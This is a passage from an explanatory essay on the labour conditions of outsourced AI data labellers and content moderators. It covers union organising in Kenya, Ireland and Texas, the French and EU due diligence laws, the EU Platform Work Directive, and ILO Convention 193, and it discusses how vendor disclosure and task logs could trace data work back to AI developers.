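In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, mostly through contractors, formed the African Content Moderators Union. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Richard Mathenge, who recounts the formation of the moderators' union in *Data Workers Organizing*, had led a team at Sama. The Data Labelers Association, another Kenyan group, represents data labelers, including those who work on platforms. Its president, Joan Kinyua, joined the moderators in opposing the outsourcing bill in 2025.

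These groups have had more success with courts, researchers and journalists than with employers. That is understandable, because a union normally bargains with the company that signs its members' contracts, and vendors such as Sama have little money to give. A Kenyan court ruling in 2026 may help. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, by Omelo and Nyarianya, reports that the country's main trade-union federation welcomed the ruling for letting outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplaces. It would help most where the client has staff in Kenya who already have such an agreement, since a labeller whose client has no Kenyan employees would have no agreement to share.

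Irish moderators have better access to the client, since Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin. Chris Gray, who had moderated Facebook posts through a contractor there, sued Meta and the contractor in 2019 over psychological injury. In 2021 Isabella Plunkett, who worked for the contractor Covalen, gave a parliamentary committee an account of the job that neither Meta nor Covalen had offered. Many of her colleagues feared at the time that their confidentiality agreements forbade them to speak.

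Being close to the client did not protect the YouTube Music workers in Texas. They were on the payroll of Cognizant, an IT-services company, and voted 41 to 0 to join the Alphabet Workers Union in 2023. The labour board ruled that Google had to bargain with them as a joint employer, but Google refused. In February 2024 Google's contract with Cognizant ended, and the workers lost their jobs. Google said the contract had simply expired. Despite the vote and the ruling, the union had nobody to bargain with once the client left. The Bangladesh Accord's requirement that brands keep up their orders was meant to limit this kind of risk.

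### Due diligence laws

In 2017, France passed the first broad law on supply-chain due diligence, partly in response to Rana Plaza. It applies to companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish a plan that identifies risks at its subsidiaries and at suppliers with which it has an established commercial relationship. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to order a better plan. A victim can also claim damages, but must prove that the company failed in its duty and that the failure caused the harm.

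The French law covers few AI developers. Mistral, the best-known French one, has far fewer than 5,000 employees, and so do the start-ups that buy labels in Madagascar. The law does cover Teleperformance, a much larger vendor. In 2019 unions and the French legal group Sherpa sent Teleperformance a formal demand to protect its call-centre staff better, and in 2022 the company signed a global agreement with the union federation UNI. The law may have contributed to the agreement, though the unions were also campaigning by other means. The law could also cover a large enough supermarket chain that buys AI security cameras. It is less clear whether the chain would have to examine the camera company's supplier in Antananarivo, because lawyers disagree about how many tiers of suppliers an "established relationship" covers.

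The EU directive of 2024 was meant to go further, but governments and the European Parliament weakened it before it took effect. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover, and now covers only those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. For companies from elsewhere, the threshold for turnover within the EU rose from €450 million to €1.5 billion. The revision also removed the EU-wide right to sue for damages, so victims will depend on each country's national law.

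The higher thresholds make little difference to the largest buyers of data work. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each earn far more than €1.5 billion in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so fast that their EU sales seem likely to reach that threshold too. Most American vendors, such as Mercor and Scale AI, probably fall below it, but their clients would have to consider them as suppliers.

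The directive also covers indirect suppliers, and it includes work done to develop a service, so labels for a chatbot should count. Companies can concentrate on the parts of the chain where severe harm is most likely. That could favour data workers who handle violent material, because journalists and courts have already documented the risk, but it may do less for a platform worker who loses a third of an hour's pay to unpaid waiting. EU countries must write the due diligence rules into national law by 26 July 2028, according to Linklaters (2026), and companies have to comply from the following year.

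The loss of the common right to sue may matter more than the higher thresholds. Without that right, enforcement depends largely on national authorities, which can fine companies but may have little interest in an office in Nairobi. The main French judgment so far concerned work in France. In 2023, after a union complained about subcontractors that used undocumented workers, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, but did not order it to pay the workers anything.

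### Laws for platform workers

Laws on platform work start from the worker's contract. The EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that people are employees if a platform controls and directs their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also limits automated management by requiring a person to make any decision to close a worker's account and by letting the worker ask for an explanation and a review. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and each designs its own version of the presumption.

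The directive covers people who do platform work in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It therefore covers the worker in Portugal who received emails about tasks at one in the morning, but not someone who works from home in Egypt for Clickworker, a German platform. A similar law in Kenya would not have helped Sama's staff, because they were already employees. This fits the finding by Tubaro and colleagues that legal status is not the root of data workers' disadvantage.

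On 12 June 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty that could protect people outside Europe. Convention 193 on platform work passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. The convention expressly covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation. Governments must ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how people work and are paid.

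The treaty gives even genuine freelancers some protections, including the right to organise and bargain collectively, protection from forced labour and discrimination, and a safe and healthy workplace. It therefore goes beyond reclassification and fits the evidence on data work better. But it binds only countries that ratify it, which then have to change their own laws. A country that depends on platform earnings may hesitate to ratify it, since Remotasks left Kenya without needing any legal reason. If many supplier countries ratified together, platforms would have less to gain from moving.

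| | French law | Amended EU directive | EU platform directive | ILO Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties** | Large companies based in France | Very large companies with enough EU business | Platforms with workers in the EU | Governments that ratify, which must regulate platforms |
| **A labeller at a Kenyan vendor** | Covered if the client is | Covered if the client is | Not covered | Probably not covered |
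| **An Egyptian on a platform** | Covered if the client is, though distant tiers are doubtful | Covered if the client is | Not covered | Covered if Egypt ratifies |
| **An Outlier worker in Portugal** | Covered if the client is, though distant tiers are doubtful | Covered if the client is | Covered | Covered if Portugal ratifies |
| **Timing** | In force since 2017 | National law due by July 2028 | National law due by December 2026 | After ratification |

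The two kinds of law complement each other. Due diligence law applies across borders but requires only reasonable efforts from companies. Platform law gives workers definite rights against the platform, though it does not address the price the client pays.

### Tracing work back to the client

After Rana Plaza collapsed, activists searched the rubble for labels and order forms to find out which brands had used the factories. Some brands denied any connection until the evidence appeared. A shopper can see from a shirt's label where it was made, but a chatbot has no such label, and someone who pays for it has no way to learn who rated its answers or on what terms.

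Confidentiality makes it harder to establish who is responsible for working conditions. Workers often sign agreements that forbid them to describe their projects, and many see only a code name instead of the client's name. As a result, they can't easily ask the client for help, and a court or regulator may not know which company to investigate. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss group PersonalData.io had to piece together the links between vendors and clients for their map of African data work. Jessica Pidoux, who directs PersonalData.io, told Rest of World that subcontractors go to countries where the state is "a bit fragile", as quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

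Clients have legitimate secrets. A list of vendors and tasks could tell a competitor what a developer plans to improve, as Scale AI's clients feared when Meta bought a stake in the company. Nike made a similar argument about its factories until students persuaded American universities to demand disclosure from companies that made clothes with university logos. In 2005 Nike published a list of its factories, and it remained the world's largest sportswear company. AI developers could publish their vendors' names and office locations without describing any project. Universities and governments buy a lot of AI, so they could demand this disclosure in their contracts even if ordinary users never ask for it.

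Work done at home is harder to inspect than work in a factory or an office, because a labour inspector can't visit thousands of homes. Someone working alone also has no colleague to confirm their account of unpaid hours. The clothing industry has this problem too, because many factories pass embroidery and beading on to women who work at home, often without telling the brand.

However, digital records could make data work easier to trace than clothing. A garment factory can keep one set of time sheets for the auditor and another for the payroll, and a shirt contains no record of who sewed it. A labelling system normally records which account did each task, when, and for which project. An inspector could use those records to work out every worker's hourly pay, rejected work and some of their waiting time, without visiting anyone. Researchers did this on a small scale when they used a browser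 plug-in to measure the unpaid time of 100 people on Mechanical Turk.

The records would miss time a worker spends reading instructions on paper or waiting with the program closed, and they may not show who did the work when several relatives share an account. The larger obstacle is that clients and vendors hold the records and have little reason to hand them over, though courts can sometimes compel them to. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered Uber and another ride-hailing company to give drivers data about how their systems assigned work and imposed penalties. Kenya's data protection law also gives people a right to see personal data that companies hold about them.

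The Kenyan moderators' case may show how useful such records are as evidence, because the dispute over surveillance features is about what Meta's software recorded. If Meta's logs contain each moderator's breaks, speed and errors, it will be harder to argue that only Sama managed them.
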